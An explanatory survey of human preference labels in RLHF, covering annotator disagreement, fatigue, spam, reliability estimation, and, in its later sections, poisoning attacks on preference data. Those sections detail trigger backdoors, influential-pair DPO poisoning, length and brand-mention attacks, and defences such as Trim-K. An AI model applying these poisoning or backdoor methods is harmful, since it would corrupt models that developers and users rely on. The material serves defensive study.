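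Using the spread also made the model more cautious. The researchers collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers, and paired a harmful response to each with a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. Two distributional models did worse, at 31% and 32%, when the researchers compared average scores. When they compared pessimistic scores, taken from the bottom 1% of each range, the rates fell to 20% and 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than the ordinary model's.

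A distributional model is still limited by anonymous labels. From the labels in the 60–40 example, we can infer only that the gap between the average scores is about a quarter of the combined spread, not whether that spread comes from two groups of users or from flipped labels.

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on every annotator's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. They measured how often a model ranks a pair that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%. The improved version reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy, and a model that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These models can flag some pairs for a closer look, but they would miss many others.

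Some distributional models allow for much less disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models disagreement about how good a response is, but only among annotators who agree on which response is better. The method treats labels that rate the rejected response above the chosen one as errors and removes them.

### A score for each annotator

If a developer knows which annotator gave each label, they can make the annotator an input to the reward model, so the score becomes $r(x, y, a)$. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. One gives each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared model. The other represents each annotator by an embedding, which works better when there are thousands of annotators with few labels each. In the 60–40 example, either design could learn that some people want short answers and others want long ones.

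An older family of models also tracks individual annotators, but assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how often each person gets it wrong. These models can treat differences in taste as errors. If most annotators want short answers, the model may estimate that someone who always picks the long one is always wrong, and then count that person's vote for a long answer as evidence for the short one.

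Annotator-specific scores are most useful if the assistant can work out what a new user wants. Demographic data may not help much with this. Xu and Jurgens report that traits such as age and gender don't consistently explain people's labels on less socially charged tasks, and that modelling them may bring only limited gains. A few of the user's past choices would be more direct evidence of what they want.

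If the assistant can't tell users apart, the developer still has to combine the scores into one policy. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to a single target. For some requests, the policy can avoid choosing, for example by giving a short answer and offering more detail.

### When the developer's criteria decide

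Some of these labels could reasonably be called errors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions count because of who made them.

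In the first role, an annotator who departs from the developer's criteria has made a mistake, however sincere the preference. If a company wants its assistant to answer briefly, a label preferring the long answer is as wrong as a misclick, and the company can overrule it. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, writing that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. It generally looked for contractors who agreed with those researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let the annotators for HH-RLHF decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't select them for agreement.

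A label can be wrong by a developer's criteria only if those criteria cover the case. Instructions to choose the most helpful response don't specify a length, so an annotator who prefers the longer one hasn't broken any rule. Coyne argues that many instructions leave unclear whether annotators should apply company policy, their own judgement or the community's standards, and suggests that this may partly explain why they agree so little.

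Coyne also objects to developers who present their labels as the public's choice after removing the annotators who disagreed with them. This makes the public seem responsible for the developer's decisions. Coyne recommends splitting the annotation task into separate questions and deciding what role annotators should play in each. A developer could set its own rules for dangerous requests, ask doctors whether medical answers are correct, and let users decide how long their answers should be.

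## Fatigue, inattention and low effort

A dissenting label shows what someone wants only if that person compared the two responses, and annotators sometimes don't. Discussions of "fatigue" often don't distinguish between annotators who become less careful over a session, annotators who are careless throughout, and spammers or AI tools that do the work in an annotator's name. These problems produce different patterns in the data, including in answers to check items, which are pairs whose right answer the developer already knows.

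| Problem | Likely traces | What else could leave them |
|---|---|---|
| Decline over a session | Runs of the same answer get longer, and the annotator misses more check items late in the session | Harder pairs at the end of the queue |
| Steady lack of care | Short response times and missed check items from the start | A fast reader, or many clear pairs |
| Random clicking for pay | Agreement with other annotators close to chance | Someone who misunderstood the instructions |
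| Answers from an AI tool | Few missed check items and close agreement with an AI judge | A careful annotator with similar taste |

### Does quality fall over time?

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of this question, found almost no decline. It analysed about nine million image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

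| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

These workers could stop whenever they liked, which probably helped keep their accuracy steady. In a follow-up experiment, some workers had to get 96% of check items right and others only 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, but of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their own score, 200 quit once they fell below it. A contractor with a daily quota may not be free to stop. The study also compared the beginning and end of periods that could last months, so a decline that happened every evening and reversed overnight would hardly show.

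*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, by contrast, reports that agreement between the three students who labelled its Setswana tweets fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, while the runs of identical labels described earlier grew longer.

The longer runs of the same label are weak evidence that annotators had stopped paying attention. Neutral and negative tweets each make up more than 40% of the dataset, so even an annotator who labeled shuffled tweets perfectly would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. A more lopsided mix of tweets could raise that average to the 1.9 that the study found in later batches.

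The students may have talked while they worked, which could also help explain the fall in agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The paper suggests that students who worked at the same time shared a context and a similar level of energy. But the line between neutral and negative is blurry, so near-perfect agreement could also mean that they discussed the tweets. The software hid their labels from each other but couldn't stop them from talking. If they did talk, the early agreement would have been too high, and the later fall would be weaker evidence of fatigue.

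Neither study involved preference labels, and there is little evidence on those. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that the quality of ordinary two-way choices fell by 0.08 an hour. This figure is of little use because it comes from five annotators and the paper doesn't define its quality measure. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) logged how long seven people took over each of 60 pairs of short stories, and found that the fastest of them kept a steady pace with no sign of rushing. But this finding covers only one person, whose attention could have slipped even though their pace didn't change.

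*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best large-scale evidence on whether voters became less attentive over time. It covers 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. If attention had declined, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner would have drifted towards 50%, but it showed no trend in 2024.

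This test could miss a moderate change. Suppose the stronger model wins 65% of those votes. If another 10% of the votes became random over seven months, the model's share would fall by about 0.2 points a month, which is within the study's margin of error. The analysis also follows voters over months, so it doesn't measure changes within a session.

The same voters did become harder to please. For an average pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and it also rose among returning voters. A developer who sees long-serving annotators reject more responses might mistake higher standards for fatigue.

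### Telling careless annotators from quick ones

Some workers put in little effort without making errors that a check would catch. Hata and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the workers who described images used generic sentences that suit almost any picture. These sentences were true, so they counted as accurate.

Normal response times in preference labelling vary enormously, so short times, the obvious sign of low effort, are hard to interpret. Choosing between two responses took 45 seconds on average in Du's study and 419 seconds in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and the responses long. In the story comparisons, the median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds across the seven annotators. The fastest was a professional reader, and leaving that person out changed the overall result about as much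 as leaving out much slower annotators.

Annotators may also choose quickly because the choice is easy. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference, but only among similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The response times were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how well real ones would work, but it suggests that deleting the fastest labels could remove some of the clearest preferences.

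It is hard to say how common carelessness is in preference data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 judgements, or 16%, for incomplete pairs, missed check items or other odd behaviour, but does not report how many fell under each. For Chatbot Arena, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) calculated that if 10% of votes were apathetic, two of the three models it examined could move five places in the ranking. The 10% is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate of how many voters don't care. The paper points out that a single apathetic vote looks the same as an honest vote on a close pair. Comparing a user's overall ranking of the models with other people's is a more promising way to detect apathy, but it requires many votes from the same user.

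### Spam and AI tools

Journalists have documented spam in commercial labelling, mainly at Scale AI, which hires contractors to produce and rate training data. According to internal documents that *Inc.* obtained and Futurism summarised, spam overran a Scale AI project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents list "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes", and the spammers were often still paid.

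Catching spammers is error-prone. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which relays reporting by *Business Insider*, describes company spreadsheets that marked some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in accounts for AI training work, so the person giving the labels may not be the person who passed the entry test.

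This reporting shows that spam reached at least one large project, but it gives no error rate for preference labels. The Google documents mostly describe bad writing.

Research on AI use by crowd workers has the same gap. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used a language model to summarise texts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at around 30% and found that asking workers not to use AI and disabling copy and paste cut it by about half. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) also concludes that such measures reduce AI use but don't end it. These estimates are all for writing, where AI saves the most effort, and they date from 2023, when far fewer people used these tools.

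A worker who asks an AI model which response is better damages the data differently from one who clicks at random. The labels may be quite good on average, but they carry the model's biases, and workers who consult the same model make the same mistakes.

### When fatigue adds noise and when it adds bias

Tiredness can make people less sensitive to the difference between two responses. Let $a$ be an annotator's attention, with 1 for fully alert and 0 for not reading at all, and let $h$ be a habit that favours the longer response. When the better response is the shorter one, the chance that the annotator picks it is

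$$P = \sigma\big(a\,(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}) - h\big)$$

The table assumes that the better response's true score is 1 point higher.

| | No habit ($h=0$) | Slight habit of picking the longer response ($h=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert ($a=1$) | 73% | 65% |
| Tired ($a=0.3$) | 57% | 48% |

Tiredness weakens annotators' judgement but doesn't strengthen the habit. In annotators without the habit, it moves the chance of choosing the better response towards 50%, much as random flips do. Most labels from tired annotators who have the habit favour the worse response, because their judgement no longer outweighs it.

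Fatigue therefore acts as random noise if tired annotators don't habitually favor certain kinds of response and the pairs they see while tired are a random sample. In the earlier example of coin flips on the last 400 pairs, the second condition was not met when those pairs all came from one topic.

### Could a strained workforce shift the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that annotators under lasting strain start to prefer replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay any advice. The strain could come from distressing material in the preference task, or carry over from safety labelling if the same people do both jobs. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and no one has shown that strain changed any model's preference labels.

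They use illustrative numbers to show why a small shift could matter. Suppose strained annotators give 20% of the labels and choose the validating reply 15 percentage points more often. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward model scores the validating reply 0.12 points higher. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the fully trained policy would produce that reply 77% of the time instead of 50%.

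Annotators who share conditions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average of their labels is only about as precise as the average from 48 independent annotators. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure.

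The proposal comes with five predictions. The most direct is that annotators prefer validation more strongly the more disturbing content they have seen. Only companies with annotator records can test this. The other predictions concern the trained models. For example, strong validation should appear mainly in answers to people in distress, and much less in answers to factual questions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot that would measure such features in three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. The pilot would test only whether the measurements work, not whether strain had any effect. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for that model's preference training, so annotator strain could not have affected those ratings. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

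### Breaks, shuffling and check items

Shorter sessions and breaks address a decline directly, though none of these studies measured how much they improve preference labels. Shuffling the queue separately for each annotator keeps annotators from all being tired on the same pairs. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, shuffled 200 comparisons separately for each group of annotators, allowed breaks, and discarded responses from people who picked the same side almost every time.

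Check items catch people who don't read at all. Someone who flips a coin has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten checks right. Someone who reads three quarters of the pairs and guesses on the rest has a 64% chance, even if every check is obvious to anyone who reads it. Skimmers may do better, because obvious pairs need little attention. Annotators who have an AI tool choose for them will also usually pass.

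Checks therefore work better when they continue throughout the job and their results are pooled. Hata and colleagues hid three checks in every task of 58 questions and scored each worker on the latest 30 checks, so that one slip wouldn't lead to a rejection. They also found that a worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy at the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average. Early screening can identify many careless workers, but it can't detect a worker who later sells the account.

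### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When several people label the same pairs, a developer can look for careless annotators without knowing any right answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, with clinicians' assessments of patients as their example. As *Dynamic Task Allocation for Crowdsourcing Settings* (2017) explains, the classical model gives each person a reliability score, the probability $p_i$ of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If annotators err independently and neither response is favoured in advance, the log-odds that A is better are

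$$\sum_{i \text{ chose } A} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ chose } B} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A person who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who guesses at random gets zero. These reliabilities are unknown at first, so the method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each person's reliability, as *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes.

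Suppose five people label the same 1,000 pairs. Three are careful and right 90% of the time, and two flip coins.

1. The majority vote serves as a provisional answer. It is right on 92% of pairs.
2. The careful annotators match the provisional answers 89% of the time, and the coin-flippers 57%.
3. These rates give weights of 2.1 and 0.3. Two careful annotators now outvote the third one and both coin-flippers together.
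4. The new answers are right on 97% of pairs. The coin-flippers match them only 50% of the time, so their weight drops to zero.

Now suppose the worse response flatters the user in 200 of the pairs, and the careful annotators like flattery so much that they are right on only 20% of those pairs. A plain majority vote of all five annotators gets 18% of these pairs right. The reliability-weighted vote gets 10%, because it removes the coin-flippers, who sometimes picked the better response by chance.

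Adding a sixth annotator who isn't swayed by flattery and is right on 90% of all pairs wouldn't help. The next table compares each person's true accuracy with their estimated reliability.

| Annotator | Actually right | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, but likes flattery | 76% | 90% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Careful, and sees through flattery | 90% | 74% |

The method measures agreement with the group, so it rates the best annotator below the three who share a bias. Two workers who copy from the same AI tool would also confirm each other. Adding check items in which the flattering response is wrong would expose the problem, because the correct answers to those items don't come from the group.

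Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which rules out this version of the method. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses comparisons that share items. Its model multiplies the score gap by each worker's reliability, a number between −1 and 1 much like $a$ above. A negative value means that the worker tends to pick the worse item.

They tested it on judgements of which of two faces is older and which of two passages is harder to read. When they added artificial spammers, who made up as much as 44% of all workers, the model performed far better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. On the original data it made little difference, raising accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2% for faces and from 68.0% to 69.6% for passages. The publishers of the face data had already used check items to remove poor workers, which left fewer errors to correct.

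The face dataset also suits the method unusually well because each face appears in about 55 comparisons, whereas a language model's response often appears in only one. Estimating reliability for such responses would require a reward model that generalises across them, an extension that Shejole and colleagues leave to future work.

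## Labels planted by an attacker

An attacker chooses which labels to get wrong, unlike a tired or biased annotator. Suppose the maker of a sleep supplement pays an annotator to get an assistant to recommend it. The annotator can give false labels only on pairs about sleep, label the rest honestly, and pass every check item.

### What an attacker can do, and what for

Attackers differ in how much of a training example they control.

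| Attacker's access | Chooses the prompt | Chooses the responses | Chooses the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses labels in a finished dataset | No | No | Yes |
| Adds new pairs to a public dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works as an annotator who also writes prompts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Votes as an ordinary user | Yes | Only through the wording of the prompt | Yes |

Some attackers might want to make the model worse in general. Others might want to change one behaviour everywhere, on one topic, or only when the prompt contains a trigger, which is a word or phrase the attacker has picked. Researchers call a behaviour that appears only with a trigger a backdoor.

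How many labels an attacker needs depends largely on their goal. An attacker who wants to do general damage has to outweigh the honest labels on the same kinds of pairs. An attacker who uses a trigger doesn't have to, because no honest annotator uses it. If an attacker adds a trigger to 0.5% of the pairs and reverses their labels, the dataset's error rate rises by at most half a percentage point, but nearly every label on a pair with the trigger is wrong.

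### Hidden triggers

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The attacker adds a secret trigger to harmful prompts and labels the more harmful response as the preferred one. If the attack works, the trained model behaves safely until someone types the trigger, and then helps with harmful requests of any kind.

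The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 reward model scored the harmless response higher.

| Pairs poisoned | Ordinary test prompts | Same prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model that reversed all its usual choices would score about 27%, so the reversal was almost complete at 5% and only partial at 0.5%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts never fell, so a developer who tested only those would have seen nothing wrong.

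The policy was harder to poison. The backdoor appeared in the final model only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the data, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. When the attack targeted a single topic, murder, 3% was enough, but the effect hardly spread to other harmful topics. With a second pass of reinforcement learning, 3% was also enough for a general backdoor, though a weaker one.

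One reason is that the attacker labels nothing during reinforcement learning, so the policy has to write a harmful response by itself before the reward model can reward it. The experiment also reused the same prompts in both stages, so poisoning 0.5% of the pairs put the trigger in only about 212 of the prompts for reinforcement learning, compared with about 2,100 at 5%. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates planted labels because it already has to handle disagreement among annotators. This explanation is less convincing, because the reward model, which learns from those noisy labels, was easy to poison.

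DPO has no separate reward model, which might make it an easier target. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, using the same data and three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they poisoned random pairs, the attack on DPO also needed 4% to 5% of the pairs. When they picked the pairs with the most influence on training, they report that 0.5% was enough.

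The 0.5% figure depends on how long the model trains. The next table shows how harmful GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers to prompts with the trigger, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Pairs poisoned | Passes through the data | Random pairs | Influential pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 1.99 | 2.09 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4% | 2 | 2.45 | 4.18 |
| 4% | 5 | 3.43 | 4.24 |

After two passes, 0.5% had almost no effect. After five, it did about as much as 4% of random pairs.

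Finding the influential pairs also takes unusual access. The researchers needed the whole dataset and a copy of the model trained on clean data, whereas an annotator sees only some of the pairs. The most influential pairs differed between models: Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

Without a trigger, the attack became impractical. On Mistral, poisoning 25% of the pairs, chosen for their influence, had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random.

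Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, an idea similar to ROPO's filter, missed most of them, probably because planted labels agree with each other and a model that has learned the trigger fits them easily. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen for their influence but did poorly against those chosen at random.

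### Attacks without a secret word

In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker only reverses labels, aiming to make the model's answers longer. Longer answers cost more to generate, and companies often charge by length. The researchers reversed 5% of the harmlessness labels in the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and trained LLaMA-7B with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

When the attacker chose pairs that would teach length without disturbing the safety ranking, the model gave longer answers than an unpoisoned one on 73% of prompts. The average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments), and harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Choosing at random among pairs whose rejected response was longer worked less well for the attacker on both counts, with longer answers on 57% of prompts and harmful answers at 13.7%.

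A developer who found a bias towards length in labels like these couldn't tell from the labels alone whether it was ordinary or planted by an attacker. Wang and colleagues also limited the effect to questions that begin with "How", a trigger that a search for strange words wouldn't find. The poisoned model gave longer answers on 70% of those questions and 54% of other prompts.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker more control in *Best-of-Venom*. Their attacker adds new pairs to a public dataset, and so writes the responses as well as the labels. The goal is to make the model mention one of six names, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. They added 3,500 pairs (1% of the original data) to Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of 349,000 pairs built from Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

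An 11-billion-parameter model then wrote 32 responses to each prompt, a poisoned reward model picked the best, and the model trained on those picks. The researchers counted the attack as successful if at least 10% of the selected responses mentioned the name in the intended light. After three rounds, it had succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, the share was at least 95%. Praising Coca Cola in nearly every answer would make the attack obvious, so a real attacker would have to aim for a lower share. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five of the twelve unfavourable cases the share stayed at 3% or below.

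Many of the planted labels were correct. Most of them marked a well-written response that mentioned the name as better than one that the original annotators had rejected. Reward models trained without the planted data also scored the response with the name higher in 80% of such pairs on SHP and 58% on HH-RLHF. Trusted people who relabeled the pairs would therefore keep many of the planted labels, because the attacker's influence comes from choosing which responses to compare.

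The attack also relied on using the planted responses twice, first as examples for fine-tuning and then to train the reward model. Best-of-N can select only from what the fine-tuned model writes. Every attack succeeded when that model mentioned the name in the intended light in more than 5.3% of its responses. At that rate, 32 draws have about an 82% chance of including a mention, compared with 3% if the model mentions the name once in a thousand responses. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model instead, best-of-N selected few of the planted mentions until most of the responses contained one. They recommend using different data sources for fine-tuning and for the reward model.

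### An ordinary user with a vote

The weakest attacker has only a user account, and can write prompts and vote on the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who words prompts so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes that answer. They mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B with KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

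The trained model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. But when the question was open-ended, the model gave its original answer, even with up to 40% of the examples poisoned. When half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the false statement 16% of the time.

Insecure programming was easier to teach. With the original 10% of poisoned examples, the model skipped a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to overwrite what it knows. They also describe the attack as comparably effective under DPO, but their figures for DPO are much lower, at 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

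### Why the required shares differ so much

| Experiment | Model and training | Trigger | Share poisoned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 reward models | Yes | 0.5% | Usually prefers the harmful response |
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 policies, reinforcement learning | Yes | 5% | Harmful answers on any topic |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 7B policies, DPO | Yes | 0.5% influential or 4–5% random | Harmful answers on any topic |
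| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Mistral 7B, DPO | No | 25% influential | Same as reversing a random 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, reinforcement learning | No | 5% chosen | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, repeated best-of-N | No | 1% or 4.6% added | Intended mentions in 18 of 24 cases |
| Hillel and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, KTO | No | 10% | False choices up from 5% to 51–65% |

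Much of the apparent disagreement about whether training on human feedback resists poisoning arises because experiments defined a successful attack differently. Reversing a reward model's preferences on trigger prompts is easier than producing a harmful policy, since the policy must still learn the behavior from the reward model. Similarly, it is easier to make a model choose a false statement from two options than to make it produce that statement on its own.

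Competition from honest labels explains most of the rest. In HH-RLHF, nearly every harmlessness label bears on whether the model should be harmful, so an attacker without a trigger has to overcome them all. Few honest labels bear on whether an answer should mention Coca Cola, so poisoning 1% of the data was enough to change whether the model mentioned it.

### Why knowing the flip rate doesn't help

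Robust DPO corrects for randomly flipped labels when a developer knows how common they are. When an attacker has reversed the labels, using their exact number in this correction can make things worse.

Take the attacker from the earlier example, who reverses the labels on all 200 pairs about a painkiller in a dataset of 1,000. Suppose that honest annotators would prefer the better response 80% of the time on every topic. The developer correctly sets the flip rate to 20%. With many labels for each kind of pair, the two methods would learn these preferences for the better response:

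| Topic | Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painkiller | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Everything else | 0% | 80% | 100% |

As with the flattery labels, the correction strengthens whatever most labels favour. On the painkiller, that pushes the policy further towards the attacker's goal, and on the other topics it corrects for noise that isn't there.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tested robust DPO on 160,000 SHP pairs with 30% of the labels reversed. It measured how far the trained policy ended up from one trained on clean labels, using Kullback-Leibler divergence over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Robust DPO reduced this distance from 0.041 to 0.010 when the flips were random. When the flips were chosen to steer training towards a particular policy, it increased the distance from 0.289 to 1.079, although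 it was given the correct flip rate both times.

### What a limited number of flips can do

A different kind of guarantee limits the number of reversed labels and allows for the worst possible choice of them. It rests on a result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) that reversing a label always changes its pull on the margin by the same amount. In the tides example, the two possible labels pulled the margin in opposite directions with forces of 0.25 and 0.75, so reversing the label changes the pull by 1. The two forces add up to 1 whatever probability the model gives to the label, so the change is always the same.

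To turn this into a statement about the whole model, Yang and colleagues assume a log-linear policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}$$

Suppose $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numbers that describes a response to a prompt, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the descriptions of the preferred and rejected responses. Reversing the label changes the gradient of the DPO loss by $\beta v$, whatever the current weights are, so an attacker or a defender can calculate the change before training begins.

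The result also gives a minimum number of flips. Let $g^\dagger$ be the total gradient of the honest labels' loss at the policy the attacker wants. Training settles on that policy only if the flips cancel $g^\dagger$. Yang and colleagues scale the descriptions so that one flip contributes at most $2\beta$, which means the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $g^\dagger$ has length 100, no attacker with fewer than 500 flips can reach that exact policy. But calculating $g^\dagger$ takes the honest labels, which someone who already suspects the dataset doesn't have.

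This formula helps explain another disagreement, over whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of labels. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the number of pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered most. In their test on fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. These results can both be right, because honest labels that bear on the attacker's goal add to $g^\dagger$ and raise the number of flips needed, while labels about unrelated matters add almost nothing.

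### Trim-K step by step

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a defence called Trim-K, which removes the pairs whose labels would do the most damage if someone had reversed them. It doesn't try to identify which labels were reversed.

1. The developer chooses K, an upper limit on the number of labels an attacker could have reversed.
2. Each pair gets an impact score, $s = \beta\|v\|$, the size of the gradient change from one flip. Reversing the label turns $v$ into $-v$, which has the same length, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label.
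3. The developer removes the K pairs with the highest scores.
4. DPO trains on the remaining $N-K$ pairs.

The attacker may have reversed up to K of the remaining labels, but none of those pairs has a score above $\delta$, the highest score left. The surviving flips can therefore shift the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Removing honest pairs also shifts the gradient. The paper bounds this shift by $(K\delta + S)/N$, where $S$ is the sum of the K removed scores. Suppose a developer removes 200 of 1,000 pairs, the removed scores average 0.16, and the highest remaining score is 0.10. The surviving flips can then shift the gradient by at most 0.025 and the removal by at most 0.052, so the total shift is at most 0.077.

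Under ordinary DPO, the worst an attacker could do is reverse the 200 highest-scoring labels, which shifts the gradient by at most $S/N$, or 0.032. The formula for Trim-K contains $S/N$ plus two more terms, so the bound a developer can calculate for it is never lower than the bound for ordinary DPO. Trim-K gives a better guarantee only if removing the honest pairs changes the gradient much less than its bound allows, and checking that again requires the clean labels. The paper says that its bounds don't rank the methods.

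The paper then converts the gradient shift into a limit on how far the weights and the policy can move. This conversion divides by the curvature of the loss, which can be very small, so the limit can be loose. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights increases the curvature, but it also restricts the policy when there is no attack.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs and gives those with high scores less weight. In the main experiment, with K at 48,000, the highest-scoring pair had a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway down the list had 0.30, and those near the cut-off had almost 1.

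### How Trim-K performed

The table gives distances from the clean policy in the SHP experiment, where lower is better. Each attack reversed 30% of the labels.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs reversed | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
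| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker reversed exactly the pairs that it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It removed 20,232 reversed labels but also 27,768 unreversed ones. The share of wrong labels fell from 30% to 25%, but the policy ended up further from the clean one than with no defence, presumably because the lost unreversed labels had been counteracting the attack.

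Against the targeted attack, the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it only slightly more, to 0.118. WDPO, a method designed for changes in the population of annotators, reached 0.103. However, its distance was between 0.096 and 0.103 in every test, including one with no attack. A method that learned little from any labels could produce the same pattern.

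Trim-K does harm when nobody has attacked. With clean data and K still set to 30%, the distance was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. In a version with the penalty, removing pairs at random from clean data did less harm than removing the same number of high-impact pairs.

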